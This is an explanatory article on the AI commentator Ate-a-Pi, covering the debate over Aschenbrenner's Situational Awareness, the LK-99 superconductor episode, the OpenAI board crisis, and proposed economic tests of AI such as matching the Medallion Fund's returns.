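# Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) on AI progress, labs and economic disruption

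## The account and the debate it writes about

Ate-a-Pi is the pseudonym of a commentator on artificial intelligence who has posted on X as @8teAPi since about 2022 and publishes longer pieces on Substack. Ate-a-Pi writes about the companies that train advanced AI and the people who work in them, the chips those companies need, China's position in the field, and the effect of AI on markets and jobs. The posts usually take the form of long threads, each telling one story or making one argument. In the summer of 2023, Ate-a-Pi followed the personal quarrels behind LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor. A year later, Ate-a-Pi replied to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. That reply is the best preserved of Ate-a-Pi's comments on AI.

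People in the AI industry do much of their public arguing on X. Axios, in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), described a site where model releases, research papers, hiring moves and executive departures circulate in real time, sometimes before the news appears elsewhere. Its example that week was Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who announced his resignation on X and posted a thread about his safety concerns. Commentators there write for readers who already know the day's news and can reply immediately, so someone reading a post two years later often has to work out what it was responding to.

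### Where the posts can be read

The best place to read a post is the account's own page on X or Substack, which shows the full wording, the date and the rest of the thread together. Going through years of an X account systematically is harder, because X's terms of service forbid scraping, the automatic copying of pages. In July 2024 the European Commission objected that this ban shut out even researchers whom EU law entitles to the site's public data. The Commission added, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, that X's official data interface seemed either to deter researchers or to leave them paying disproportionately high fees. What an outsider can check about an old post therefore depends a good deal on who copied it at the time.

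Some writers quote a post under the account's name, which keeps Ate-a-Pi's words but usually leaves out the rest of the thread. Others only summarise it, so the reader gets the summariser's view of what mattered.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter on AI with very long weekly issues. He also appears as an analyst elsewhere, for instance on *Zvi's POV*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that covered half a year of AI news. In June 2024 he collected reactions to Aschenbrenner's essays. He quoted one passage by Ate-a-Pi on how to measure machine intelligence. He also linked to a longer response and summarized it in one sentence about scaling, cost, public appetite for the technology, and China.

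Mowshowitz has strong opinions and does not hide them, which bears on how far readers can trust that sentence. In *AI #69*, a weekly issue from the same month, he discussed Safe Superintelligence, the company that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had just started, and called founding it "The Worst Possible Thing". But he also reprinted the founders' announcement at length, so readers could compare it with his verdict. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued that a machine built to minimise a cost function cannot run out of control, because the function cannot fall below zero. Mowshowitz included LeCun's post and a rebuttal by the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky before adding that LeCun was not thinking well. When he transcribed a six-minute clip of Donald Trump on AI, he told readers that he had cut some of the hosts' talk and supplied the punctuation.

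So his direct quotations are good evidence of wording. But he publishes quickly, which is a weakness. Mowshowitz warns subscribers that corrections after posting are common and that the website has the most accurate version. One such correction in the June issue is a bracketed note that a puzzle-test result might not have been a record, although its author had announced it as one.

Mowshowitz's paraphrases need more caution. He had read the book-length *Situational Awareness* closely, but when he had Aschenbrenner review a draft of his analysis before publication, he found that their positions were a lot closer than he had realised. His one-sentence summary of Ate-a-Pi's thread, in a post that deals with dozens of people, rests on much less. On at least one point he did not bend the summary toward his own opinion, since he thinks China is well placed to steal the AI companies' secrets but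 reports that Ate-a-Pi doubted China would try very hard. It seems fair to rely on the summary for which way Ate-a-Pi leaned on each question, but it omits the reasons and how firmly Ate-a-Pi held each view.

### Labs, compute, scaling and AGI

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data, and can take months. According to the researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as Davidad, the main training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 lasted from about January to August 2022.

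Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations. In June 2024, Mowshowitz covered an argument over SB 1047, a California AI bill, in which one participant put Meta's Llama 3 405B at somewhat more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, which gives an idea of what its drafters thought a frontier model cost at the time.

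Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more compute and data. It is appealing because measures of performance have tended to improve fairly smoothly with each tenfold increase in compute (an "order of magnitude", or OOM in the essays' shorthand). But each increase costs ten times as much as the one before.

A small experiment from June 2024 shows that the same arithmetic applies when people run a finished model. François Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks language models mostly memorise, had offered a million-dollar prize for a system that could solve his ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 candidate programs per puzzle, kept those that best fitted the examples, and added a debugging step. He got 51% on the test set, against 34% for the previous best published result. Each doubling of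 the number of candidates added about three percentage points. If that rate held, thirty more points would take ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as many programs.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether scaling is enough by itself. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, an early champion of large models, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026 onward, give or take a few years.

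Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though writers set the threshold differently. Yudkowsky took AGI in Aschenbrenner's main graph to mean an AI that can do AI research at human level, which is a narrower test and perhaps a more consequential one. Superintelligence (ASI) is the later stage at which machines far outperform people.

### *Situational Awareness*

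OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he denies, before he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He started from trends in compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his term for tools and techniques that free abilities a model already has. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, extended the trends, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

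By then, he thought, AI would be a drop-in remote worker, able to take over a remote employee's job without special setup. Copies of it would do AI research and speed up progress further, and superintelligence would follow within a few years at most. The computing clusters behind this would cost $100 billion and later perhaps $1 trillion, and electricity would be the tightest limit. He wanted them built in the United States, probably running on natural gas, and warned against building them in dictatorships.

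Aschenbrenner also held that the labs' security was so poor that China could steal both their models and the methods for building better ones. He expected even a few months' lead in superintelligence to decide a war, so he thought such theft could be catastrophic for the United States. He predicted that the US government would recognize the stakes and take charge of the labs through a partnership he called "The Project", and he urged readers to help make it competent. He considered controlling superintelligent systems a hard but ordinary engineering problem, and he thought a secure American lead would give researchers time to solve it.

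### What the argument rests on

Nearly all of this depends on the forecast of capabilities. Mowshowitz examined which of the essays' claims depended on others, and found that if AI is not about to start speeding up its own development, most of the rest no longer holds, including the trillion-dollar cluster and The Project. It matters little whether the date is 2027 or 2029. The case for better security holds regardless, because he thought the labs' defences were inadequate even against ordinary threats.

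Dalrymple recalculated Aschenbrenner's AGI date using different estimates, from the research group Epoch AI. They have training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and better algorithms multiplying that by another three, so a lab's effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. By his calculation, this moved the date from the end of 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a difference he joked about. His own forecast was later, with the third quarter of 2029 as the most likely date and even odds of AGI by the second quarter of 2031.

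Yudkowsky's complaint was about the graph's other axis. Even a perfectly straight line can't show when AGI will arrive if nobody knows how far up that axis AGI lies. He accepted that 2027 was possible because people knew too little to rule it out. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found the conclusion plausible but the argument invalid. Several other readers, including Ate-a-Pi, objected to the school-age labels. This seems the most damaging technical criticism, because better data on compute can't resolve it.

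On X, the forecast soon circulated without its qualifications. Mowshowitz recorded a post with 11.8 million views announcing "AI super intelligence by 2027", and another user pointed out that Aschenbrenner's date was for an automated researcher. Yudkowsky asked not to be blamed for the forecast if 2027 passed without it coming true, though he expected to be blamed anyway.

People in these arguments sort each other into doomers, who think advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and accelerationists, who want it as fast as possible. "Doomer" is often an insult. Bensinger proposed milder labels based on the chance a person gives of AI destroying most of the future's value, with "wary" for 2 to 20%, "alarmed" for 20 to 80%, and "grim" above that. Mowshowitz liked the attempt but doubted that anyone would use the words. Aschenbrenner is hard to place on either scheme because he wanted America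 to build superintelligence first, but also described the transition as frightening and wanted tight security at the labs.

Aschenbrenner disagreed most sharply with people who shared much of his forecast. Bensinger agreed that superintelligence could be five to fifteen years off and that the labs were not serious about the danger. But he thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to learn to control such systems in that time, and he called for an international halt. Aschenbrenner answered that such an agreement could not be reached with China and would not hold if it were. Mowshowitz, who was less sure than either, said both men might be right that the other's plan would fail, in which case, without a third option, "we probably all die".

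## The LK-99 superconductor, the OpenAI board crisis and lab personnel

In the summer of 2023, a year before the argument over Aschenbrenner's essays, much of the technology crowd on X spent several weeks arguing about a Korean material called LK-99. Ate-a-Pi was one of the accounts they followed on the subject. The episode had little to do with AI, but it involved both a quarrel among scientists and a testable claim in physics. Within a month, reporters and laboratories had produced enough evidence on both to check what a commentator had said about them.

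### The claim and its two papers

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields. Known superconductors work only when very cold or under extreme pressure, which is why MRI machines need bulky cooling equipment. A material that superconducted at room temperature and normal pressure would make power grids more efficient and many large machines cheaper.

"The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor" appeared online on 22 July 2023 as a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Its listed authors were Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, who worked at a private company in Seoul called the Quantum Energy Research Centre, and Young-Wan Kwon of Korea University. A few hours later, Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim posted a second preprint without Kwon but with four other co-authors, including Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist at the College of William & Mary in Virginia.

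Both papers concerned lead apatite, a mineral, with copper replacing roughly one lead atom in ten (Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O, with x between 0.9 and 1.1). The team thought the copper put the crystal under internal stress, which made it superconduct at temperatures up to 127 °C. Making it took four days of grinding and baking but no very specialised equipment, so many people could try.

Margaret Harris of Physics World (2023) reported in *Have scientists in Korea discovered the first room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?* that commenters quickly linked the two author lists to the Nobel Prize, which at most three people can share. They suggested that somebody had wanted to settle the three names first.

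Douglas Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, noticed that what looked like the same magnetic measurements appeared in both papers on very different scales. He called the scale in the three-author paper "unphysical". The six-author paper gave a figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ electromagnetic units per gram. Multiplying by a density of about 7 grams per cubic centimetre, and then by 4π to convert the units, gives a magnetic susceptibility of about −0.022. Natelson said this would be about 36 times the value for graphite, and exciting if accurate. A solid piece of superconductor would have a susceptibility of −1, so even the more believable figure was about 2% of the full effect.

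The evidence most people saw was a video Hyun-Tak Kim posted on 25 July, which showed a piece of LK-99 partly floating above a magnet with no liquid nitrogen visible. A superconductor floats because it expels the magnet's field, which physicists call the Meissner effect. But a diamagnetic material, which magnetises weakly against the surrounding field, will also float if the magnet is strong enough, as frogs and strawberries do. Richard Greene, a University of Maryland physicist who had worked on superconductors since the 1970s, saw in the team's data that the floating sample was strongly diamagnetic even when it was not supposed to be superconducting.

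Hyun-Tak Kim told New Scientist, in an interview relayed by Vice, that the sample lifted only partially because it was imperfect. That could have been true, but a piece of rock with no superconductor in it might have behaved the same way, so the video couldn't settle the matter.

### Ate-a-Pi's part

A guide for newcomers to the LK-99 discussion, posted on X at the time, recommended accounts by speciality. One had broken the story to 29 million views, and another was translating Korean web forums. The guide described @8teAPi as "serving the K-drama", a reference to Korean television serials, and listed the questions this involved: who had fired whom, who had joined when and how long they had worked on it, who Kwon was and why he had released the first paper, and whether a professor named Chair was behind it all.

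Know Your Meme's *LK-99 / Room-Temperature Superconductor* (2023) also describes a summary of events that Ate-a-Pi posted on 31 July. The summary discussed an X user called Iris, who was trying to make LK-99 in her kitchen. A search for the text of Ate-a-Pi's LK-99 posts found none of it, so this account relies on these two descriptions.

The two descriptions are enough to classify the 31 July post as mostly relayed, since Ate-a-Pi was summarising other people's news. Neither suggests that Ate-a-Pi had spoken to anyone on the Korean team. Without the post's wording, it is impossible to tell how much of the rest was inference or embellishment to make a good story.

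### The people

Other people's work on the same questions gives some idea of what a careful account would have contained. On 30 July, Seo, Kang and Kim (2023), three Koreans who described themselves as ordinary people familiar with academic publishing, compiled a history of the team from its papers and from press interviews.

In 1993 Tong-Seek Chair, a chemist at Korea University, proposed a theory of superconductivity that other scientists did not accept, and he spent years looking for a material that would prove it. In 1999 one sample showed odd magnetic behaviour at somewhere between 27 and 77 °C, and two more samples did the same, but the yield was too low and the material too impure to study. Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim both left academia, and Kim went on to develop hearing-aid batteries. Chair died in 2017 after asking that the work continue, and Lee and Kim resumed it that year with money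 that seems to have come from former lab members.

Korea JoongAng Daily later reported in *The man behind the LK-99 superconductor controversy* (2023) that Lee earned his doctorate in 2004 with a theoretical thesis on another possible superconductor and founded the company in 2008. The company's website had gone offline after listing Samsung SDI and LG Innotek as partners, though both denied any partnership.

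Seo and colleagues found that Kwon joined later, through a shared research project on the material's magnetic properties, and served as the company's chief technology officer until early 2023. Lee told the Yonhap news agency that Kwon had resigned as a director four months before the preprints. A source told Korea JoongAng Daily that the two had split over where the research should go next. That account fits the papers, because in his preprint Kwon explained LK-99 with his own theory, which appears in neither the six-author preprint nor the group's earlier article in a Korean journal.

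None of these accounts describes a firing. The guide's "who fired whom" may have been a joke or may reflect something Ate-a-Pi had written. If Ate-a-Pi reported a firing, the later evidence is against it.

The participants mostly agree about what happened with the first paper. Kwon uploaded it. Hyun-Tak Kim said he had not known about the upload and that the paper contained "many defects", and the rest of the group posted their own version in reply. Gizmodo's *South Korean University Investigating Author of Those Viral Superconductor Claims* (2023) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Korea University had opened an inquiry into a complaint that Kwon had published without his co-authors' permission. The university expected the inquiry to take about six months.

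Kwon gave a different account. A reporter translated some of his remarks and posted them on X, and Inquirer Technology's *LK-99 paper will allegedly prove its validity* reprinted them. In that translation, Kwon called his relationship with Lee decent, said that length limits had forced him to write up only half of the material, and said that only Lee could make LK-99. These remarks don't explain why he uploaded the paper when he did. The Nobel theory would explain the timing, but it came from onlookers who based it on the number of authors.

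Lee's story changed within a day, so an X post that accurately repeated his first interview would soon have been out of date. On 27 July he told the newspaper Chosun Biz that Nature had turned down a paper in 2020, so the team had published in a Korean journal first and posted the preprints online afterwards. On 28 July he told Yonhap that Kwon had posted without consent and that the team had asked for the paper's removal. Seo and colleagues thought the second version more likely because it matched Hyun-Tak Kim's, and suspected that Lee had first tried to hide the trouble.

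Ate-a-Pi deserves some credit for the choice of subject. The quarrel was real, it explained the odd pair of papers, and a university thought it serious enough to investigate. The guide preserves only Ate-a-Pi's questions, so we can't judge from it whether the answers were right.

### The replications

The evidence was against LK-99 almost from the start, although for a few days it did not look that way on X. Harris's *'Room-temperature superconductor' LK-99 fails replication tests* (2023), published on 15 August, reported that V. P. S. Awana's group at India's National Physical Laboratory made a sample that became weakly magnetic on top of a strong magnet, where a superconductor would have expelled the field. Zhiqi Liu and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing made a sample that behaved like a semiconductor, with a large electrical resistance at room temperature.

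Theorists then gave believers some encouragement. On 31 July, Sinéad Griffin of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published a computer simulation of LK-99's electrons. She and a team in Shenyang had independently found "flat bands", ranges in which an electron's energy hardly changes with its momentum. Flat bands can be a sign of superconductivity. Griffin cautioned that they appeared only if the copper atoms sat in a position that was hard to get them into. But she announced her paper on X with a clip of Barack Obama dropping a microphone, and fans were elated. On 1 August, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a successful replication at around 40%.

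Over the next two weeks, experimenters worked out what the Korean team had probably seen. Awana's group made a new sample from purer ingredients, and X-ray measurements showed that it matched the original material more closely. It was diamagnetic but still not a superconductor. Shuang Jia and colleagues at Peking University got a few small flakes to levitate and found that each contained a little ferromagnetic material (magnetic in the way iron is), which could explain the video.

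A group led from Princeton by Andrei Bernevig and Leslie Schoop found that its best LK-99 crystal contained at least three different substances, which helps explain why laboratories following one recipe got different results. Ross Colman, who took part in a replication in Prague, complained that the recipe left out essentials, such as the size of the equipment and that the mixture melts at 925 °C. The Princeton theorists calculated that even the structure the Koreans had assumed would have the wrong type of flat bands, which tend to produce magnetism. This weakened the argument, made by some fans, that the replications had failed because the samples were badly made. The theorists also found that copper was unlikely to enter the crystal in large enough amounts to matter.

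That left the electrical evidence, a sharp drop in resistance a little below 400 K (127 °C). Wei Wu, Jianlin Luo and colleagues in Beijing also saw the drop, but traced it to copper sulfide, an impurity the Korean team had acknowledged in its samples. Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at around 385 K, and a mixture of it with LK-99 loses much of its resistance at that point. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, was suspicious of the temperature at which the Koreans had reported a tenfold drop, precisely 104.8 °C (about 378 K). "I was like, wait a minute, I know this temperature," he told Nature, as quoted in the University of Illinois' *LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023).

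Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University in Australia, called Wu and Luo's result "the final nail in the coffin". He added that failed replications can't prove that the original samples contained no superconductor, and that he thought the Koreans were competent scientists who had fooled themselves. Colman kept "a spark of hope" that some rare impurity was responsible, though nobody might ever find it if only one grain in a batch was superconducting. On 10 August, after his own failed attempt and advice from Lee and Hyun-Tak Kim, Awana posted that LK-99 was "still hopeful", according to Asia Business Daily. But on 23 August the University of Illinois (2023) quoted Nature's report that, after dozens of attempts, many specialists were confident that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

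### Belief in the physics

Whether Ate-a-Pi encouraged people to believe in LK-99 comes down to the 31 July post about Iris. She was a soil scientist by her own description. She had begun posting her attempt on 29 July, complaining about the Korean team's methods and changing some of the steps, and on 30 July she shared photographs of a speck that a magnet seemed to be holding up. According to Know Your Meme, the joke that a "Russian catgirl" might have beaten the world's laboratories delighted the tech enthusiasts on X, and Ate-a-Pi's post was one example of their interest. (Iris clarified on 1 August that she was a Russian national born in Ukraine and that the catgirl was her girlfriend.)

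Ate-a-Pi drew readers' attention to Iris, a kitchen chemist, and a picture of a levitating speck. Levitation alone proves very little, though readers could easily have concluded from the thread that LK-99 had already been replicated. No surviving description has Ate-a-Pi saying that the material worked, and a person can enjoy Iris's story without vouching for her chemistry.

It was possible to write about the people involved and stay cautious about the physics. The day before Ate-a-Pi's post, Seo and colleagues covered many of the same people and concluded that LK-99 was unlikely to be a room-temperature superconductor, though worth watching. Bernevig was harsher in August, telling Harris that social media and memes had been "completely detrimental to progress in this field". His criticism was of social media in general, and it seems unfair to apply it to one account. Still, a serial about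 the discoverers gave people a reason to keep following the story whatever the laboratories found, so Ate-a-Pi probably added to the excitement even if every post was careful about the science.

### OpenAI, Q* and staff moves

A search found no posts by Ate-a-Pi on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, the rumoured project Q*, or strategy and staff moves at the labs, though the account may well have written some. The board crisis ought to be a better test, since AI companies and the people in them are Ate-a-Pi's usual subject.

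Anyone who finds one can now check it against sworn testimony. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. News reports then linked the firing to a letter in which staff researchers had warned the board about Q*, which could supposedly solve grade-school mathematics. Denials soon followed. Other people blamed effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many members worry about AI.

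In testimony released in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a former board member, said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had held back because most of the board was friendly to Altman, until departures changed the balance. His memo to the other directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025), said this confirmed his argument at the time that the fight was mostly about honesty and management and very little about safety. If he is right, a 2023 post that blamed Q* or the effective altruists was mostly wrong.

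Sutskever's testimony needs checking too, because some of it is second-hand. He said he heard from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that Altman had set her against a colleague. Helen Toner, another director who voted to fire Altman, disputes his account of the board's brief merger talks.

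## Measuring AI by what it does in the economy

In the June 2024 passage that Mowshowitz quoted, Ate-a-Pi objected to the school-age labels in *Situational Awareness*, complaining that measures such as "high schooler" and "vastly superhuman" were "so so muddy". Ate-a-Pi suggested two ways to judge an AI by its results instead.

An AI passes the Medallion test when it matches the Medallion Fund, which Ate-a-Pi described as the best-performing hedge fund (a private investment pool, usually open only to wealthy or professional investors) run by humans. It passes the allocation test when it becomes "a more efficient allocator of global resources than the market economy", which Ate-a-Pi equated with the end of capitalism as we know it.

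Ate-a-Pi liked these tests because they are concrete, do not rely on human yardsticks such as IQ, and require an AI to keep adapting as conditions change. Ate-a-Pi also noted that both the fund and the market combine the intelligence of many people and do better than any one person could.

Both tests set a very high bar. An AI could do every office job as well as the person who now holds it, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI, and still fail them. The tests give some meaning to "vastly superhuman", but they can't show whether GPT-4 was like a high schooler.

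### Medallion's returns

The mathematician Jim Simons and his colleague James Ax launched the Medallion fund in 1988 at the firm that became Renaissance Technologies. Ate-a-Pi put its return at 62% a year over 30 years, six times the market's 10%. Compounding makes the difference in final value far larger than sixfold. After 30 years, a dollar grows to about $1.9 million at 62% a year, compared with about $17 at 10%.

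Both rates match published figures. The investment blog Of Dollars and Data reports that Medallion returned 62% a year before fees from 1988 to 2021, and The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* puts the market's return at 10.0% a year from 1988 to 2018.

Higher figures for Medallion also circulate, mostly because writers average the returns differently. The finance professor Bradford Cornell, whose results CXO Advisory summarised, calculated a compound return of 63.3% a year before fees for 1988 to 2018. The simple average of the same yearly returns was 66.1%, which The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* gives as a rounded figure. A simple average is higher than a compound return whenever returns vary. For example, a fund that gains 100% one year and loses 50% the next has a simple average return of 25% a year but no overall gain. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 71.8%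 for 1994 to 2014, which leaves out the fund's weaker early years.

The 62% return is before fees, which Ate-a-Pi did not mention. Renaissance charged 5% of the money invested and 44% of the profit, which left investors with 37% a year, according to Of Dollars and Data. At that rate, money grows about 12,600-fold over 30 years, less than a hundredth of the before-fee result.

The before-fee figure is probably the right one for testing skill, since it shows what the trading itself earned. But an AI also costs money to run. Ate-a-Pi expected cost to slow AI down, but did not say whether to deduct it from the profit in this test. On a $10,000 investment, running a large model all year could cost more than the trading earned, even at Medallion's rate of profit.

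### Why the money could not keep compounding

Nobody turned a dollar into $1.9 million this way. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, calculated that compounding Medallion's yearly returns without interruption would have turned its initial $20 million into $78 trillion by the end of 2018. The entire US stock market was worth less than that two years later, at $51 trillion. Medallion's actual trading profits over those 31 years were a little over $100 billion.

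The difference comes from the fund's limited size. Renaissance held it at around $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and at around $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, and took the profits out. Guo and Liu illustrate the effect with a fund that starts each year with $100 and earns 50%. After two years its owners have $200, counting the $50 they took out after the first year. If they had left everything in, they would have $225. If they take the profits out every year for ten years, their money grows by only 19.6% a year, although the fund earns 50% each year.

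Renaissance had good reason to limit Medallion's size. The fund makes money by finding many patterns in market data and taking a small profit from each. Large buy orders push the price up until no profit is left. Guo and Liu suggest that $10 billion may be the most the fund can handle.

Guo and Liu put Medallion's true compound return at 31.8% a year before fees. This is a fair estimate of how fast the original $20 million grew, but it would be a poor target for an AI because it falls the longer the fund stays capped, even if the trading is as good as ever. The figure falls because Guo and Liu assume that profits earn nothing once withdrawn from the fund, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In 2018, Medallion made $7.6 billion on $10 billion, a return of 76%, but the total in their calculation grew by only 7.9%.

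So a 62% return is a reasonable target, but it should specify the amount invested. An AI that earned 62% on $10 billion, year after year, would match Medallion, while one that earned it on $10,000 would not.

The test could show real skill in four years instead of 30, provided nobody had picked the AI from hundreds of candidates after seeing the results. Medallion's yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation (a measure of how much they varied) of 31.7 percentage points. If an AI's returns had the same average and varied as much, its four-year average would be uncertain by about 16 points, which is small compared with Medallion's lead of more than 50 points over the market. Four years of results could not show whether the AI would keep winning after other traders had adapted.

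Competition makes the test harder to interpret. If every fund, including Renaissance, can rent the same highly capable model, they will all find the same patterns and bid away the profit. AI might then be far better than any human trader even though no fund earns 62%.

A fairly narrow program could also pass. Medallion already depends heavily on computer models. Its co-chief executive Robert Mercer once explained that the model sometimes generated a signal to buy Chrysler and sometimes one to sell it. He was apparently unaware that Chrysler had been taken over and its stock no longer traded. A better version of that model might beat Medallion without being able to do anything else.

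### AI models with real money

AI companies' models had done badly in public trading contests by the spring of 2026. Justina Lee of Bloomberg wrote in *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing* (2026) that AI was not ready to replace a fund manager.

One of her clearest examples was Alpha Arena, a competition run by the startup Nof1. Awesome Capital's *Wall Street Keeps Testing AI Traders* (2026) reported that eight models received $10,000 each and traded US technology stocks for two weeks. They took part in four competitions with different strategies, some defensive and some using borrowed money. Together the models lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable.

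The models also behaved very differently under identical instructions. In one contest, xAI's Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

These results are far below Medallion's, but two weeks is too short to test for that level of skill. A return of 62% a year is about 1.9% every two weeks, or $187 on $10,000. Technology stocks can easily move more than that by chance, so a model as good as Medallion might have lost money, and a mediocre one might have won. Losing a third of the money across 32 attempts is harder to blame on bad luck, although the attempts were not independent because the models all traded the same kind of stock. Newer models might do better.

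The investment firm Bridgewater Associates has reported more success with a $2 billion AI fund. Its chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said the fund was producing "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do", as quoted in Matt's newsletter item *Bridgewater CEO*. Alpha is return beyond the market's. If Bar Dea is right, the AI is finding opportunities that Bridgewater's staff miss, while managing far more money than the Alpha Arena models did. But he is describing his own product, and returns can differ from those of human traders and still be far below 62%.

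### Could an AI replace markets?

The allocation test is much more ambitious. Every economy has to allocate steel among uses such as bridges and cars. In a market economy, companies and households do this without a central office. They each respond to prices, and their decisions change those prices in turn.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for this arrangement in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought the planner's main difficulty was knowledge, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another that a machine is standing idle. Nobody could report all such facts to a central office before they went out of date. Prices make most of the reporting unnecessary. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without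 having to know why.

Faster computers alone do not answer this. The socialist economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1960s that a computer could solve an economy's equations almost instantly, but Hayek's objection was that the planner would lack the right numbers to put into them. An AI that talked to everyone all day could collect far more of those numbers than any ministry. It would still have to deal with factory managers who exaggerate how much steel they need, and with customers who don't know what they would give up for something until they see the price. If the AI took its information from market prices, it would depend on the market it was meant to outdo.

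The test seems hard to run on the world economy. There is no second world to compare it with. The usual measure of output adds up goods at their market prices, which an economy without markets would not have. Economists call an allocation efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but a very equal society and a very unequal one can both meet that definition. People would also have to hand over the economy before they knew the result.

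A small version is possible in the laboratory markets that the economist Vernon Smith developed, where the experimenter privately tells each buyer what an item is worth to them and each seller what it costs. The experimenter can calculate the largest possible gain from trade and see how much of it the group achieves. An AI planner could work with the same people without seeing their private numbers, and the experimenter could compare the share of the gain it achieves with the market's.

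One result from this field counts against using allocation to measure intelligence. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that programs making random offers achieved nearly all the possible gain, as long as the rules stopped them from trading at a loss. In simple markets, then, much of the success comes from the rules, and clever traders add little.

Passing one of Ate-a-Pi's two tests would also tend to make the other harder. Traders like Medallion profit when prices are slightly wrong, and their trades help correct those prices. An AI that passed the Medallion test would therefore tend to make market prices more accurate, which would make the market harder for a planner to beat.

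Successful AI planning would not automatically end capitalism either. Capitalism involves private ownership as well as markets, and shareholders could own the planning AI. Voters might also prefer to keep choosing their own jobs and purchases, even if the AI could arrange them more efficiently.

### Jobs and business

Despite these problems, Ate-a-Pi was right to look for results that companies can't produce by training a model on the test questions. Markets keep changing, partly because people respond to whatever worked before. The bigger weakness is that an AI might not pass either test until long after it had changed the economy. An AI that answered phones and kept accounts as well as people do could transform most office work while still losing money on technology stocks and falling short of Medallion's returns.

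Employment figures could show such a change sooner. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in 2026 that if AI were replacing white-collar workers on a large scale, the effect would appear first in India and the Philippines, where many people work in outsourced call-centre and office jobs. Fortune reported that he found the opposite. Call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

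This is decent evidence against mass replacement in those two countries so far. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because call centres might have hired more people without it. The unemployment rates also cover all workers and start in 2021, when both countries were still recovering from the pandemic.

A search found no posts by Ate-a-Pi on jobs or productivity to compare with these figures. The closest surviving comments are about company strategy. In April 2024, Ate-a-Pi wrote about an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which had just released its Llama 3 models for anyone to download. Mowshowitz summarised parts of that commentary in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*.

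Ate-a-Pi said that Zuckerberg did not expect the AI itself to be the product, an observation Mowshowitz thought was "especially on point". Ate-a-Pi also speculated that Zuckerberg could be realistic about AI because Meta did not need to raise money, whereas other companies had a reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz agreed that fundraising mattered somewhat but believed the other companies' optimism was sincere. If Ate-a-Pi still suspected hype two months later, that may partly explain why a test based on trading profits appealed to him.

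Ate-a-Pi argued that giving Llama 3 away made business sense for Meta because it would undercut Character.AI, a chatbot company that Ate-a-Pi considered Meta's biggest threat, and let outsiders help with content moderation. Mowshowitz instead expected free models to help Character.AI improve its service. He also thought that giving everyone better AI would make moderation much harder, since the people flooding Meta's sites with unwanted material would have it too.

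## Scaling, cost, China and AI risk

Besides proposing the two tests, Ate-a-Pi wrote a longer reply to *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A search did not find the reply, so this account relies on Mowshowitz's one-sentence summary. According to Mowshowitz, Ate-a-Pi doubted Aschenbrenner's scaling argument but found it plausible, expected cost to slow progress, and thought that not everyone wants the technology. He says Ate-a-Pi also put China only 15 months behind, thought it would not dare try very hard to steal American secrets, and said it might restrict AI to protect Communist Party rule instead of racing.

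The claims about China matter most for Aschenbrenner's plan. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake in the race to superintelligence. A 15-month lead over China would leave the United States little room for delay, but there is much less reason for a crash programme if China would rather restrict AI than race.

### Scaling

Doubting an argument while finding it plausible is reasonable, but no later event can prove that position wrong. We also don't know which part of the argument Ate-a-Pi doubted. Ate-a-Pi may have doubted that companies would keep building much larger computing clusters, or that those clusters would produce an AI able to do a remote worker's job.

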